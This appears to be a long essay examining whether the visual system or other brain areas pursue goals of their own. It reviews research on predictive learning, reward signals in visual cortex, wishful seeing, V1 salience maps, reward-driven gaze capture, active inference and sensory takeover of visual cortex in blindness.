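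The training signals also differ in how much information they carry. Reward is a single number, so a bad result doesn't show which of millions of synapses should change. A prediction of the next image can be wrong at every point, and each error shows the direction of the correction.

### Prediction as the teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks sensory cortex learns mainly by prediction. He argues for this in a series of posts on brain-like AI, which he revised in January 2026. *Two subsystems* relies on the division described earlier, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem send rewards and corrections to a much larger part of the brain that learns from scratch.

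According to *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4: the short-term predictor*, the cortex predicts what the senses will deliver every fraction of a second and updates its model when the prediction is wrong. This is why someone opening a closet can tell immediately that somebody has oiled the hinge. In the visual system, the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, might compare the prediction with the outcome. It could receive the prediction through many weak connections from higher areas and the outcome through a few strong ones from lower areas.

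Byrnes doesn't think the brain can learn everything from prediction. If he predicts that he will sing and then sings, his prediction is correct, but it would be just as correct if he predicted dancing and danced. The brain therefore needs reward to learn which action is better and what deserves attention. Byrnes holds that only part of the learning architecture receives the main reward signal.

He also proposes that evolved preferences use a separate visual system. For example, mice have an inborn circuit for running away from a dark blob expanding overhead, which is often a bird about to catch them. The genome can attach this circuit to the superior colliculus, which develops in much the same way in every mouse, but not to visual cortex, because it can't specify in advance which cortical neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding blobs. If this is right, natural selection could make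 an animal react to snakes and faces without distorting what its visual cortex learns about them.

The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is controversial. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says that many neural network modellers support it, while most evolutionary psychologists reject it because they think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules. Structure in the visual cortex at birth could be innate or learned, because waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before many young mammals open their eyes. An essay in the magazine Asterisk supports the general division but describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details". Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. On that view, one visual area could have a training signal that favoured faces or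 food even if neighbouring areas learned only to predict.

### Is a learned model a passive store?

Byrnes has also argued that a model learned by prediction isn't a daemon. He was discussing artificial systems, but the argument can apply to visual cortex. He describes the model as an enormous structure of concepts and the relations between them, which a separate algorithm reads and edits by fixed rules. Like an atlas, such a model can be full of mistakes, but it has no goal of steering whoever uses it. Byrnes accepted that the algorithm using the model might behave badly, but he wouldn't call that a daemon either.

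The argument has two weak points when applied to a brain. Byrnes assumed that the learning algorithm would be known and fixed because nobody would run a search over learning algorithms. Natural selection did run such a search, and it could have favoured learning rules with side effects that no one would deliberately write in. The atlas analogy also needs a separate reader, and the cortex has no obvious one. The synapses that store what V1 has learned about edges also determine how activity in V1 changes from one moment to the next. In the sparse coding example, the learned features set how strongly A inhibits B.

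A learned structure that is also a mechanism could in principle come to do more than store information. The passive-model argument is therefore a reason to expect that the visual cortex has no goals, but it can't replace evidence about what the visual cortex does.

### Learning with no reward at all

One test of the claim is how much visual cortex changes in animals that receive no reward. For *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex. Some mice learned tasks for a reward, while others saw the same stimuli without one. In the task mice, neural changes accompanied improvements in behaviour, but most of these changes also occurred in the unrewarded mice, which suggests that they did not depend on reward. Reward made a clear difference only in the higher visual areas towards the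 front, where only the task mice developed a signal that ramped up as they came to expect a reward.

This is the best evidence for Byrnes's side, although it shows that most of the changes didn't need reward, not that prediction caused them. Other learning rules also work without reward. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* (2023), the artificial networks that best matched mouse visual cortex had learned by a contrastive method, which trains a network to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same picture and differently to other pictures. This method needs no labels or rewards, and the network doesn't have to predict what comes next. A network's skill at labelling photographs had no relation to how well it matched the mouse neurons, though the two are related in monkeys. The authors suggest that mouse visual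 cortex is a general-purpose system, useful for many tasks because it isn't tuned to one.

### Reward signals in visual cortex

However, reward does reach visual cortex, as early as V1. In 2006 Marshall Shuler and Mark Bear fitted rats with goggles that flashed a light into one eye or the other, and gave them a drop of water after a delay that depended on the eye. At first the neurons in V1 responded only to the light. MIT News' *Picower research finds unexpected activity in visual cortex* (2006) describes how, with experience, many of them stayed active after the light went out, until the water was due. Others stayed unusually quiet until then, or peaked around the expected time. Shuler said that the neurons were responding to what the stimuli "had come to mean".

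When a flash came before an outcome that didn't matter to the animal, V1 neurons stayed active after the flash but did not learn the delay, according to *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes Evoke Persistent but Not Interval Timing Activity in V1* (2021). When the outcome was unpleasant, the lingering activity decreased. A system that simply predicted its input should have learned the timing of a neutral event too, so this work makes it harder to argue that V1 learned when water would come just because water was another event to predict.

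*Learning reward timing in cortex through reward dependent expression of synaptic plasticity* (Gavornik, Hussain Shuler and colleagues, 2009) showed how a local network could learn the delay without understanding what water is for. In the model, activity after the flash leaves a temporary mark on the connections between neurons, and a reward turns that mark into a lasting increase in strength. Stronger connections keep the activity going for longer on the next trial. Once the activity lasts until the reward arrives, it blocks the reward signal and learning stops. This works much like a reward prediction error, but it changes only how long the network stays active.

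In rats, acetylcholine seems to be the signal that permits this learning, and neurons in the basal forebrain release it in V1. *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* (2014), a review, reports that this input affects the learning of new delays but not the use of delays already learned. The review also describes neurons in monkey V1 that signal the value of a stimulus. Attention also strongly affects these neurons, so some apparent effects of reward may arise because the animal attends more to rewarded stimuli.

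Reward signals are widespread in the mouse visual cortex. *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings from 54 mice that licked a spout for water when a picture changed. Of 54,039 units (single neurons, as far as the recordings can separate them), about a fifth, or 11,032, met the study's criteria for responding to reward. In V1, 86% of these fired less after reward, while in the highest area about half did. A drop in firing may only mean that the neuron had been more active in anticipation. Water also arrived within about 10 milliseconds of a lick, which makes responses to reward hard to separate from responses to licking. Most of the neurons responded differently to rewarded and unrewarded licks, but the mice also saw different images after the two, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of reward.

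Reward signals in visual cortex matter for this question mainly if they affect what the animal sees. Henschke, Dylda and colleagues found in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020) that V1 in mice comes to represent a stimulus more distinctly when it is associated with reward. In *Rewards Evoke Learning of Unconsciously Processed Visual Stimuli in Adult Humans* (2009), Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Takeo Watanabe gave occasional drops of water through a tube to people who had gone without food and water for several hours. They showed one eye stripes at one angle just as the water came, and stripes at another angle without water. Flashing patterns shown to the other eye kept the participants from noticing any of the stripes.

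After many sessions, the participants had become better at seeing stripes at the rewarded angle, but only with the trained eye. V1 is the last stage at which many cells respond mainly to one eye, so the learning probably happened early in the visual pathway. The participants had no task and were unaware of the stripes while they learned, so they were unlikely to be trying to please the experimenters. Reward made them more sensitive to stripes that were present without giving them a tendency to see stripes that were absent, which a system rewarded for pleasant scenes might have developed.

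### Where to be precise

Greater sensitivity to rewarded things makes sense for a visual system that can't represent everything accurately. *The evolution of lossy compression* (2017) treats perception as a trade-off between the cost of information and the cost of mistakes. In simplified form, a well-adapted animal minimises:

total cost = Σ P(x, y) d(x, y) + c × I

Here x is the true state of the world and y is the state the animal perceives. P(x, y) is how often the two occur together, and d(x, y) is the harm done by taking x for y. I is the amount of information the senses gather, and c is the energy and neural tissue needed per unit of information. Distinguishing two kinds of edible berry may not be worth the energy, because confusing them does little harm, but mistaking a poisonous berry for an edible one can be fatal. Reward and natural selection enter the formula through d, and can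 make some distinctions finer and some false alarms worthwhile.

*Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes* (Schaffner, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a study from Rafael Polania's group in Zurich, tested whether people adjust their perception in this way. Elhardt (2023) describes the design in *Visual perception is more rational than we think, shows study*. The 86 participants saw pairs of striped patterns and chose the one closer to 45 degrees. In one round, every correct choice earned 15 points. In another, the points depended on the angle of the chosen pattern and rose continuously up to 45 degrees. Perfect eyesight would have led to the same choices in both rounds, but the participants' judgements differed.

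An extreme case shows why the best use of limited eyesight should depend on the scoring. A visual system that could only tell "shallow" from "steep", with one boundary between them, would have to guess when both patterns fell on the same side. In this example, four-fifths of the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 15 degrees, and the rest evenly between 15 and 45.

| Scoring rule | Cost of a wrong choice | Best boundary |
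|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | the same for every pair | about 9.4 degrees |
| Points equal to the chosen angle | the difference between the angles | 12 degrees |

When the points are fixed, the best boundary splits the angles into two equally common groups, because this minimises guessing. When points depend on the angle, choosing a 14-degree pattern over a 40-degree one loses 26 points, while choosing 14 over 15 loses only one. The best boundary then allows more guesses among the common shallow angles in order to avoid some of the larger losses. The system misses different distinctions under each boundary, but neither boundary makes a shallow pattern look steep just because steep patterns earn more points.

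In a further experiment, participants trained with patterns in the upper part of the screen and then estimated the angle of single patterns. The earlier scoring influenced their estimates for patterns at the top of the screen but not at the bottom. Elhardt presents this as evidence that the retina itself selects useful information. The result doesn't show that the change was in the retina, because V1 and several later areas also use different cells for different parts of the visual field. But it does count against the idea that participants had merely adopted a new rule for answering, because a rule about angles should apply everywhere on the screen.

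*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020) goes much further and defends the interface theory of perception, on which physical objects are codes for fitness payoffs and don't resemble the world as it is. But payoffs can change quickly while appearances stay the same. A glass of water is valuable to someone thirsty and nearly worthless to her once she has drunk enough, yet it looks much the same. A brain that represents the water separately from its current value only has to update the value. Even if the interface theory is true, and human vision badly misrepresents the world, vision would still be well aligned with natural selection and the theory wouldn't give it a goal of its own.

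### Wishful seeing

The experiments most often cited as evidence that people see what they want to see use ambiguous pictures. In *See What You Want to See* (2006), Emily Balcetis and David Dunning told participants that a computer would assign them either fresh orange juice or an unpleasant-looking health drink, depending on whether it showed a letter or a number. The computer then briefly showed a figure that could be read as either B or 13. Across five studies with such figures, people tended to report the interpretation that got them what they wanted. Their eye movements and reaction times to related words were consistent with these reports, and further checks suggested that they had only been aware of one interpretation, which makes it unlikely that they were simply lying.

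In later studies, Balcetis and Dunning reported that people see desirable objects as closer. Participants tossing a beanbag at a gift card worth $25 threw about nine inches short on average, while those aiming at a worthless card threw about an inch too far. Gregory Francis objected in *The Same Old New Look* (2012) that these studies had succeeded too consistently. For example, if each of five experiments has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all five will detect it only about 8% of the time. Unbroken success therefore suggests that some failures went unreported or that the researchers analysed their data flexibly.

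Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued more broadly in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016) that nearly all of the hundreds of reported effects of wishes, beliefs and emotions on perception have more ordinary explanations. One is that participants sometimes guess what the experimenter wants. Earlier research had found that people wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, but Frank Durgin and colleagues found no such effect when they told people that the backpack held equipment for measuring muscle activity.

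Firestone and Scholl also tested whether such effects disappear when they should. In an earlier study, people who recalled doing something unethical rated the room as darker. Firestone and Scholl instead asked people to match the room's brightness to grey patches. If guilt made everything look darker, it would darken the patches too, and the effect would cancel out. The effect still appeared, so it probably came from how people answered.

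Firestone and Scholl's strongest objection to the B/13 result is that attention could explain it. Someone hoping for a number might attend to the gap between the two halves of the figure, while someone hoping for a letter might attend to the outline. Each would then really see the character they wanted. On Firestone and Scholl's account, desire no more alters visual processing here than it does when someone shuts their eyes. Gary Lupyan replied in *Not Even Wrong* (2016) that attention changes what people see, so calling an effect "just attention" doesn't explain it away. The dispute matters less to this question than it seems, because both accounts place the wish outside the visual system and disagree only about how early it acts.

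Yuan Chang Leong, Brent Hughes and colleagues tried to separate seeing from answering in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Motivated Seeing* (2019). They scanned the brains of 30 people who judged whether images blending a face and a scene contained more face or more scene. Before each image, another player bet on the answer. Participants gained money when a teammate's bet was right and lost money when an opponent's was right, so they had a reason to hope for a face or a scene. The actual image decided the bet, whatever they answered, and they also earned money for accuracy. Their answers were still biased toward what they hoped to see, even though this bias could only lose them money.

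To find out where the bias arose, Leong and colleagues modelled each decision as a running total of noisy evidence. Suppose the total starts at 0 and the person answers "face" if it reaches +1 or "scene" if it reaches −1. For a balanced image with no bias, each answer is equally likely. Hoping for a face could move the starting point to 0.2, which raises the chance of answering "face" to 60%. It could also make the total drift towards "face" as evidence comes in. With noise of variance 1 per unit of time, a drift of 0.2 gives almost exactly the same 60%. But the shifted starting point makes "face" answers faster on average than "scene" answers, while the drift leaves their average times equal. Response times can therefore distinguish a readiness to give one answer from a bias in the evidence.

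Leong and colleagues found both biases. The head start correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, before the image appeared, and the drift correlated with stronger activity in visual areas that respond selectively to the wanted category. This is better evidence for wishful seeing than anything from ambiguous figures, but it doesn't rule out attention as the explanation, since looking for eyes and a mouth in the mixture would produce the same drift. Brain imaging is also too slow to show whether visual areas favoured the wanted category from the start or only after signals returned from decision areas.

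### Does reward give vision a goal?

By Kenton's test of changed consequences, a visual system with a goal of its own should change what it reports when different reports become advantageous. In Polania's experiments, the effect of the old scoring rule persisted at the trained location even though participants now only had to estimate angles. In the rats, V1 continued to express delays it had already learned, even without the acetylcholine signal it needed to learn new ones. Both findings resemble the table of chess replies, which keeps giving the moves that used to be good until something retrains it.

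The bias that Leong and colleagues measured is different because it followed each new bet within seconds. But the participant had to understand the bet, remember which side the other player was on and work out which image would pay, and nothing in the experiment suggests that visual cortex did any of this. A person hoping to see a face can bias her own visual system, just as she can direct her gaze. Participants lost money through their wishful answers, and the visual areas gained nothing from them.

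Reward therefore seems to influence how finely the visual system distinguishes things and which way it errs when the visual evidence is poor. It can do this by adjusting connections in advance or by directing attention at the time. Neither requires visual cortex to represent a reward as something to pursue. The evidence is weakest for the higher visual areas, where Zhong and colleagues found a signal that anticipated reward but whose function is still unknown.

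## Does the visual system steer behaviour towards ends of its own?

Reward changes what visual cortex learns, but to pursue an end of its own or take control, the visual system would also have to influence what the person does. Its most direct influence is over the muscles that turn the eyes.

### How a map of salience directs gaze

People move their eyes about three times a second, in quick jumps called saccades. Yet Zhaoping (2025) reports in *Vision* that people typically guess they make no more than 10 or 20 a minute. Where they look matters because they recognise only about 40 bits of visual information a second, out of the roughly one megabyte that the retina sends to the brain.

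Li Zhaoping, a vision scientist in Tübingen, proposed about two decades ago that V1 guides many of these movements before the brain has recognised anything. According to her hypothesis, each place in the visual field attracts gaze as strongly as it excites the most active V1 neuron that covers it:

b(x) = r(x)

Here r(x) is the highest response of any V1 neuron whose receptive field includes place x, and b(x) is what Zhaoping calls the "bid" for a gaze shift to x. V1 sends fibres directly to the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes towards the place with the highest bid.

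The responses depend on context because neighbouring V1 neurons with similar preferences suppress each other. Suppose a bar on its own produces a response of 10, and each neighbour at the same angle reduces this by 1. In a field of horizontal bars, a bar with eight horizontal neighbours produces a response of only 2. A single vertical bar among them still produces 10, so the eyes go there without any neuron having to process the whole picture.

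People can therefore look at something before they recognise it. In one of Zhaoping's experiments, people searched more than 1,200 bars for one at a unique angle. Another bar crossed the target to form an X, which looked like a rotated version of all the other Xs. Untrained observers looked at the target within a second in about half the trials. But some people looked straight at it, decided that it was nothing special and went on searching.

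The best evidence that V1 is responsible comes from varying which eye an object is shown to, a difference people can't normally see. Observers searched for a tilted bar in a display that showed one non-target bar to the right eye and all the other bars to the left. When the right-eye bar was 12 degrees from the centre of the image, 75% of first saccades went towards it, and at 7.3 degrees 50% did. In control experiments, people couldn't tell whether such a bar was present. Few neurons beyond V1 respond mainly to one eye, so later areas are unlikely to have produced the effect. But the lateral geniculate nucleus also keeps the eyes' signals apart and may contribute.

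Recordings from monkeys fit the hypothesis too. When a monkey looked quickly at an odd bar, V1 had usually responded more strongly to the bar 40 to 60 milliseconds after it appeared, too early for feedback from later visual areas. In *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map*, Zhaoping and Zhe (2015) used the hypothesis to predict how long people would take to find a bar that differed in colour, angle and direction of motion at once. They correctly predicted the whole distribution of times from those for other kinds of odd bar, with no adjustable parameters. People usually find a target faster when it is perpendicular to the objects around it, but in *Parallel Advantage*, Zhaoping (2022) tested the hypothesis with certain pairs of black and white discs and found, as she had predicted, that a parallel target was easier to find.

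Not everyone accepts that the map is in V1. The review *How is visual salience computed in the brain?* (2017) argues that V1 detects differences in each feature separately, and that there is little neural evidence that it combines them into one map. Search times can't settle this, since another area might combine the signals. Some imaging results also contradict the V1 hypothesis. *The superficial layers of the primary visual cortex create a saliency map* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the map arises in the upper layers of V1, which pass it on to parietal cortex. Zhaoping is an author of both this paper and the behavioural tests above, so independent confirmation would be useful.

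Wherever it is in the brain, a map of this kind comes closer to the strict definition of an optimiser than anything in recognition does. Its candidates are places to look, and each has a score, but the score doesn't depend on what looking there would achieve. The colliculus selects the strongest signal without predicting what will happen next.

The score depends on the person's goals as well as on salience. The frontal eye fields also send signals to the colliculus, so the eyes can move to something dull that the person is looking for. Neuroscientists call a map that combines these influences a "priority map". Past rewards also affect it, sometimes to the person's disadvantage.

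### Looking at a loss

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, trained 26 people to find a red or green target among shapes of other colours and report the angle of a line inside it. For half of them, a correct answer usually earned 5 cents when the target was red and 1 cent when it was green. For the other half, the rewards were reversed. Colour therefore predicted the reward but not the correct answer. After 1,008 trials the rewards stopped and the task changed. Participants now had to find the one item shaped differently from the rest. It was never red or green, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour.

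Participants took 665 milliseconds on average when nothing red or green was present, 673 when another shape had the low-reward colour and 681 when it had the high-reward colour. The 16-millisecond delay is small, but a second group showed a similar one after only 240 rewarded trials. Nineteen of that group's 24 members returned 4 to 21 days later and still showed the delay. Ten people who trained for a flat fee showed no delay, so searching for the colours beforehand wasn't enough to make them distracting.

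These participants had earned money by attending to the rewarded colours, so they might have been continuing an old habit. Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015) ruled out this explanation in *When goals conflict with values*. People earned money by moving their eyes quickly to a diamond among circles. One circle was coloured, and its colour signalled whether the trial was worth, for example, 10 cents or 1 cent. Looking at the coloured circle never earned anything, and anyone who looked at it before the diamond lost the reward for that trial. People still looked at the coloured circle more often when it signalled the larger reward, so they lost large rewards more often than small ones.

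In *Don’t let it distract you*, participants looked more often at the circle that signalled a high reward, especially in their fastest saccades, even though Failing et al. had explained beforehand what they would lose by looking. Every shape also had a colour, so the circle no longer stood out. Advance knowledge does help somewhat. In *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture*, people showed less bias towards the high-reward distractor when they got specific information before a trial than when they got general instructions.

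This is the strongest case of the visual system working against a person's goals. She wants the money and knows she will lose it if she looks, but her eyes go there anyway.

### A goal or a stored weight?

This has two possible explanations. The visual system might pursue rewards, or the sight of things that signal them, and move the eyes accordingly. Or reward might leave a stored weight in the priority map that gives extra priority to, for example, anything blue. The eyes would then go to a blue circle more often, whether or not looking at it was useful.

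The experiment by Le Pelley and colleagues makes the pursuit of reward an unlikely explanation, because a system that pursued reward should avoid the coloured circle, particularly when the reward is large. Pigeons make a similar mistake. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams found that pigeons kept pecking a lit key that signalled grain even when each peck cancelled the grain.

A more precise test is to change what a reward is worth without changing what signals it, as Adams and Dickinson did when they made sugar pellets repellent to rats. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, did this with imaginary fruit. A blue circle might mean that a quick look at the diamond would win a lemon, worth 500 points, while an orange circle meant a banana, worth 10. Looking at the coloured circle first cancelled the fruit.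 After 384 training trials, the experimenters announced new values. The bias should change at once if the visual system used the fruit's current value, but if it used a stored weight, the bias should persist until further experience changed that weight.

| Change after training | If gaze follows current value | If gaze follows a stored weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits now worth the same | bias disappears | bias remains | bias remained |
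| Values swapped, type of fruit hidden after each win | bias reverses | bias remains | no clear bias |
| Values swapped, type of fruit visible after each win | bias reverses | bias changes with experience | bias reversed in the fastest saccades |

When both fruits were worth the same, the bias remained whether they were worth 10 points or 500, and even when participants saw which fruit they had won. Every participant could state the new values, so they hadn't misunderstood. The results from swapping the values are harder to interpret. Announcing the swap was enough on its own to weaken the bias, and most of the change came within the first 24 trials. Le and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to reset their attention only when one outcome is worth more than the other. This explanation needs more evidence, because each group had fewer than 30 people and some results were near the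 usual threshold for significance.

The results fit best with a stored weight that a person can partly override when she has a reason to. They don't suggest that visual cortex itself tracks what objects are currently worth. Participants learned the new values from instructions, which they had to understand and connect with the colours before the values could affect their gaze. Weights also fade. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011), the distractors stood out from the other shapes, and the extra distraction caused by past reward disappeared over several hundred trials.

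A third possibility is that the visual system's goal is to see the colour itself, like the maze-runner that learned to seek red things instead of doors. Looking at a blue circle would then count as success even if it lost the person money. Experimenters could test this by making the blue circle appear only after the person looked at a dull grey spot. A system that pursued blue should start looking at the spot as soon as it had information about the new rule, whereas a weight attached to blue wouldn't send the eyes there. If the eyes moved to the spot only after many trials, ordinary learning might have given the spot its own weight.

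Biased gaze could affect what people choose. In 2008 Carrie Armel, Aurelie Beaumel and Antonio Rangel varied how long people saw pictures of the items they were choosing between. Seeing an item for longer made people more likely to choose it if they liked it and less likely if they disliked it. Looking therefore seems to amplify existing preferences rather than create new ones. Anderson and colleagues suggest that capture by reward may contribute to addiction, but even then the visual system could draw attention to the drug without having any goal that involves it.

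### One quantity for seeing and acting

In the experiments so far, seeing and looking have had separate mechanisms. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference treats both as ways to reduce prediction error. It extends predictive coding, in which the brain reduces this error by revising its estimate. In active inference, the brain can also move the body to make the prediction come true. Someone who expects to see a cup but sees a bare table can conclude that the cup has gone, or move her eyes until she finds it.

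The quantity is free energy, which for this purpose we can write as:

F = −ln p(o) + D

Here o is the sensory input, and p(o) is its probability under the organism's model of the world. The first term, −ln p(o), is called surprise, and it is high for improbable observations whether or not the organism feels surprised. D measures how far the organism's current beliefs about the causes of o are from the best ones its model allows. D can't be negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. Perception reduces D by improving the beliefs, and action can reduce the surprise by changing o.

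If the visual system worked like this, it would have a quantity to minimise and could minimise it by changing the world, or at least its view of the world.

### The dark room

The obvious difficulty with the idea of minimising surprise is that the easiest way to avoid surprising sights is to see nothing. A creature that minimised surprise should find a dark room and stay there, or shut its eyes.

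This problem remains even if the creature considers darkness unlikely. Suppose its model gives darkness a probability of 0.1 and divides the remaining 0.9 equally between 100 lit scenes, so that each has a probability of 0.009. The surprise of darkness is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, while the surprise of any particular lit scene is about 4.7. The creature expects the light to be on, but it can still reduce its surprise by switching the light off.

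Friston, the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark discussed the problem in a 2012 paper written as a conversation. Friston answered that surprise depends on the model, and that evolution has given each kind of animal a model suited to its way of life. Humans expect to eat, keep warm and move around, so a person who stayed in a dark room would soon be in very improbable states, such as starvation. In the example, reducing the probability of darkness to 0.001 raises its surprise to 6.9, and the creature then does better with the light on.

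Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that this answer doesn't solve the problem. If theorists can credit an organism with any prediction that its behaviour requires, they can redescribe everything people want as something people predict, and the theory no longer explains why they want it. The predictions would also have to be strangely resistant to evidence. Someone who hasn't eaten for three days has good evidence that she will be hungry on the fourth, but she keeps looking for food.

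Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied that organisms are optimists of a controlled kind. They hold some predictions about their own bodies so firmly that they act to fulfil them instead of revising them. They also expect to reduce their uncertainty, and a dark room offers nothing to learn. Newer versions of active inference include this second idea explicitly, by ranking possible actions according to their expected free energy:

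G = expected surprise − expected information gain

In the original example, suppose that all 100 scenes are equally likely when the light is on, and that each reveals a different fact about the room. Seeing one scene then provides ln 100, or about 4.6, units of information.

| Action | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the light on | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Switch it off | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |

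The creature now leaves the light on, even though it still gives darkness a probability of 0.1. But the information term doesn't simply follow from the principle of minimising surprise. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed in 2021 that free energy discourages exploration when it is extended to future events in the way they considered natural. If they are right, theorists have to add curiosity as a separate assumption.

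Sun and Firestone therefore seem right that minimising surprise doesn't by itself explain why people leave dark rooms. Most of the explanation comes from curiosity and from predictions that people act on but won't revise, which are hard to distinguish from desires. Such predictions aren't much like ordinary expectations, since people often run for trains they expect to miss.

### Whose goal would it be?

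Even if active inference is correct, the fixed predictions that get people out of dark rooms are about food, warmth and other needs of the whole body. A visual cortex that minimised only its own surprise would have no reason to keep the eyes open. With them open, it would at least prefer predictable sights, but people's eye movements suggest the opposite. In 2009 Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi reported that when people watched video clips, 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. They measured surprise by how much the new image would change an observer's beliefs, which is closer to information gain than to the surprise in Friston's formula.

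Friston applies the same mathematics to single cells, so one can also describe visual cortex as minimising free energy. But, as with the bottle cap, this doesn't show that visual cortex uses free energy to compare actions.

The gaze control system's most plausible goal is to gather information. If it predicted how much each possible look would reveal and chose the most informative, it would be choosing by consequences, which a salience map doesn't do. Jiri Najemnik and Wilson Geisler found in 2005 that people searching for a faint target in visual noise did nearly as well as an ideal searcher that planned its eye movements to find the target as efficiently as possible. But rules of thumb can also produce efficient searches. In 2012 Camille Morvan and Laurence Maloney had people search among three objects, where the best place to look changed abruptly once the objects were far enough apart.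 None of the participants changed strategy, so they seem to have been using fixed responses rather than comparing the consequences of each look.

Even if the gaze system chose where to look by information gain, it would be gathering information for the person's search. It could not attempt a takeover in these models, because its only options are places to look next and each choice lasts about a third of a second.

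## Do brain areas take over each other's territory?

A brain area can gain influence by controlling the eyes, and it might also do so by acquiring more tissue. When a patch of cortex loses its usual input and starts to respond to something else, neuroscientists often say that the new input has "taken over" the patch. This is the closest thing to a contest between brain areas that anyone has studied in detail, though it is different from gaining control of what the person does. Some writers have concluded from these takeovers that individual neurons have goals.

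### How two eyes compete for a cell

Most cells in a cat's V1 receive signals from both eyes, but many respond more strongly to one. Neuroscientists call this ocular dominance. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. When they reopened it, the kittens could barely see with it, and nearly all the V1 cells they recorded from responded only to the other eye. Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect.

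Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because when Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes in other kittens, many V1 cells still responded to both, although some responded abnormally or not at all. A closed eye therefore loses most of its influence only when the other eye is open, as if the two were competing for the cell.

A simple learning rule can produce this competition. Suppose a cell's response is the sum of the signals from the two eyes, each multiplied by the strength of its connection:

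response = (left strength × left signal) + (right strength × right signal)

After each image, each connection's strength grows by half the product of the response and its own signal. This follows the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen when the cells at both ends are active together. Both strengths then shrink in proportion until they add up to 1 again, because a cell can support only a limited total. In this example, both strengths start at 0.5. An open eye sends a signal of 1 and a closed eye sends a signal of 0.2.

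With only the left eye open, the first response is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The left connection grows by 0.3 to 0.8 and the right one by 0.06 to 0.56, and scaling brings them down to 0.59 and 0.41.

| Eyes open | Left strength after one image | After three images | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left only | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The right eye loses influence even though the learning step strengthens its connection, because the left eye's connection grows more and the total is fixed. With both eyes closed, neither connection grows faster than the other, so the balance stays the same.

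Real synapses are more complicated. In 1999 Cynthia Rittenhouse, Mark Bear and colleagues found that closing a kitten's eyelid weakened that eye's influence on V1 more than silencing the eye with a drug did, which is the reverse of what the simple rule predicts. Stray activity from a closed eye seems to weaken that eye's connections, probably because it doesn't match the activity of the cell's other inputs. But this is still a local process, in which no synapse needs information about which eye is gaining influence.

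In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) found no clear evidence that the open eye sees any better after gaining cells. They also think the usual maps of V1 make the change look more dramatic than it is. These maps show sharp stripes because researchers colour each spot according to which eye produces the larger response. If a spot's responses to the left and right eyes change from 60 and 40 to 40 and 60, it changes colour, even though it responded to both eyes all along.

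### Touch in the visual cortex

Blindness in both eyes leaves much more cortex without its usual input. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues used PET, which tracks blood flow in the brain, to study people who had been blind from an early age. Reading Braille activated their primary visual cortex. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* cites this result as evidence that the neocortex is essentially a blank slate at birth.

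The activity might have been a side effect that contributed nothing to reading. Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested this in 1997 by disrupting blind readers' visual cortex with magnetic stimulation. The readers made about twice as many errors as when the researchers fired the magnet into the air. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could still feel Braille dots but lost the ability to read them after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

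Sighted adults can show a similar change within days. Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues blindfolded volunteers for five days and trained them intensively in touch (*Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, 2008). The volunteers became better at distinguishing Braille characters than people who had the same training without a blindfold, and their visual cortex began to respond to touch. Magnetic stimulation of visual cortex impaired their Braille reading but not the other group's. The response to touch was gone a day after the blindfolds came off.

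In another experiment, touch-related activity appeared in V1 after only 40 to 60 minutes of blindfolding. Long new connections can't grow that quickly, so existing ones must have become more effective. Sighted people presumably have these connections all the time, but visual input normally masks their effects.

### Dreaming as a defence

If other senses can start to use visual cortex within an hour, it might be at risk every night, because darkness deprives the brain of visual input but not of touch, sound or smell. Eagleman and Vaughn (2021) propose in *The Defensive Activation Theory* that dreaming protects it. During REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, waves of activity travel from the brainstem through the lateral geniculate nucleus to visual cortex. According to the theory, these waves keep visual cortex active so that the other senses can't take it over.

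Eagleman and Vaughn predicted that species with more adaptable brains would spend more of their sleep in REM. Direct measurements of adaptability in visual cortex don't exist for most species, so the researchers instead used the ages at which young primates start to move around, stop nursing and reach adolescence. Across 25 species, all three correlated with the proportion of sleep spent in REM. The age of first moving around accounted for 32% of the variation, adolescence for 22% and the end of nursing for 17%. Humans also spend half their sleep in REM as infants but only 10–20% as adults, and brains become less adaptable with age.

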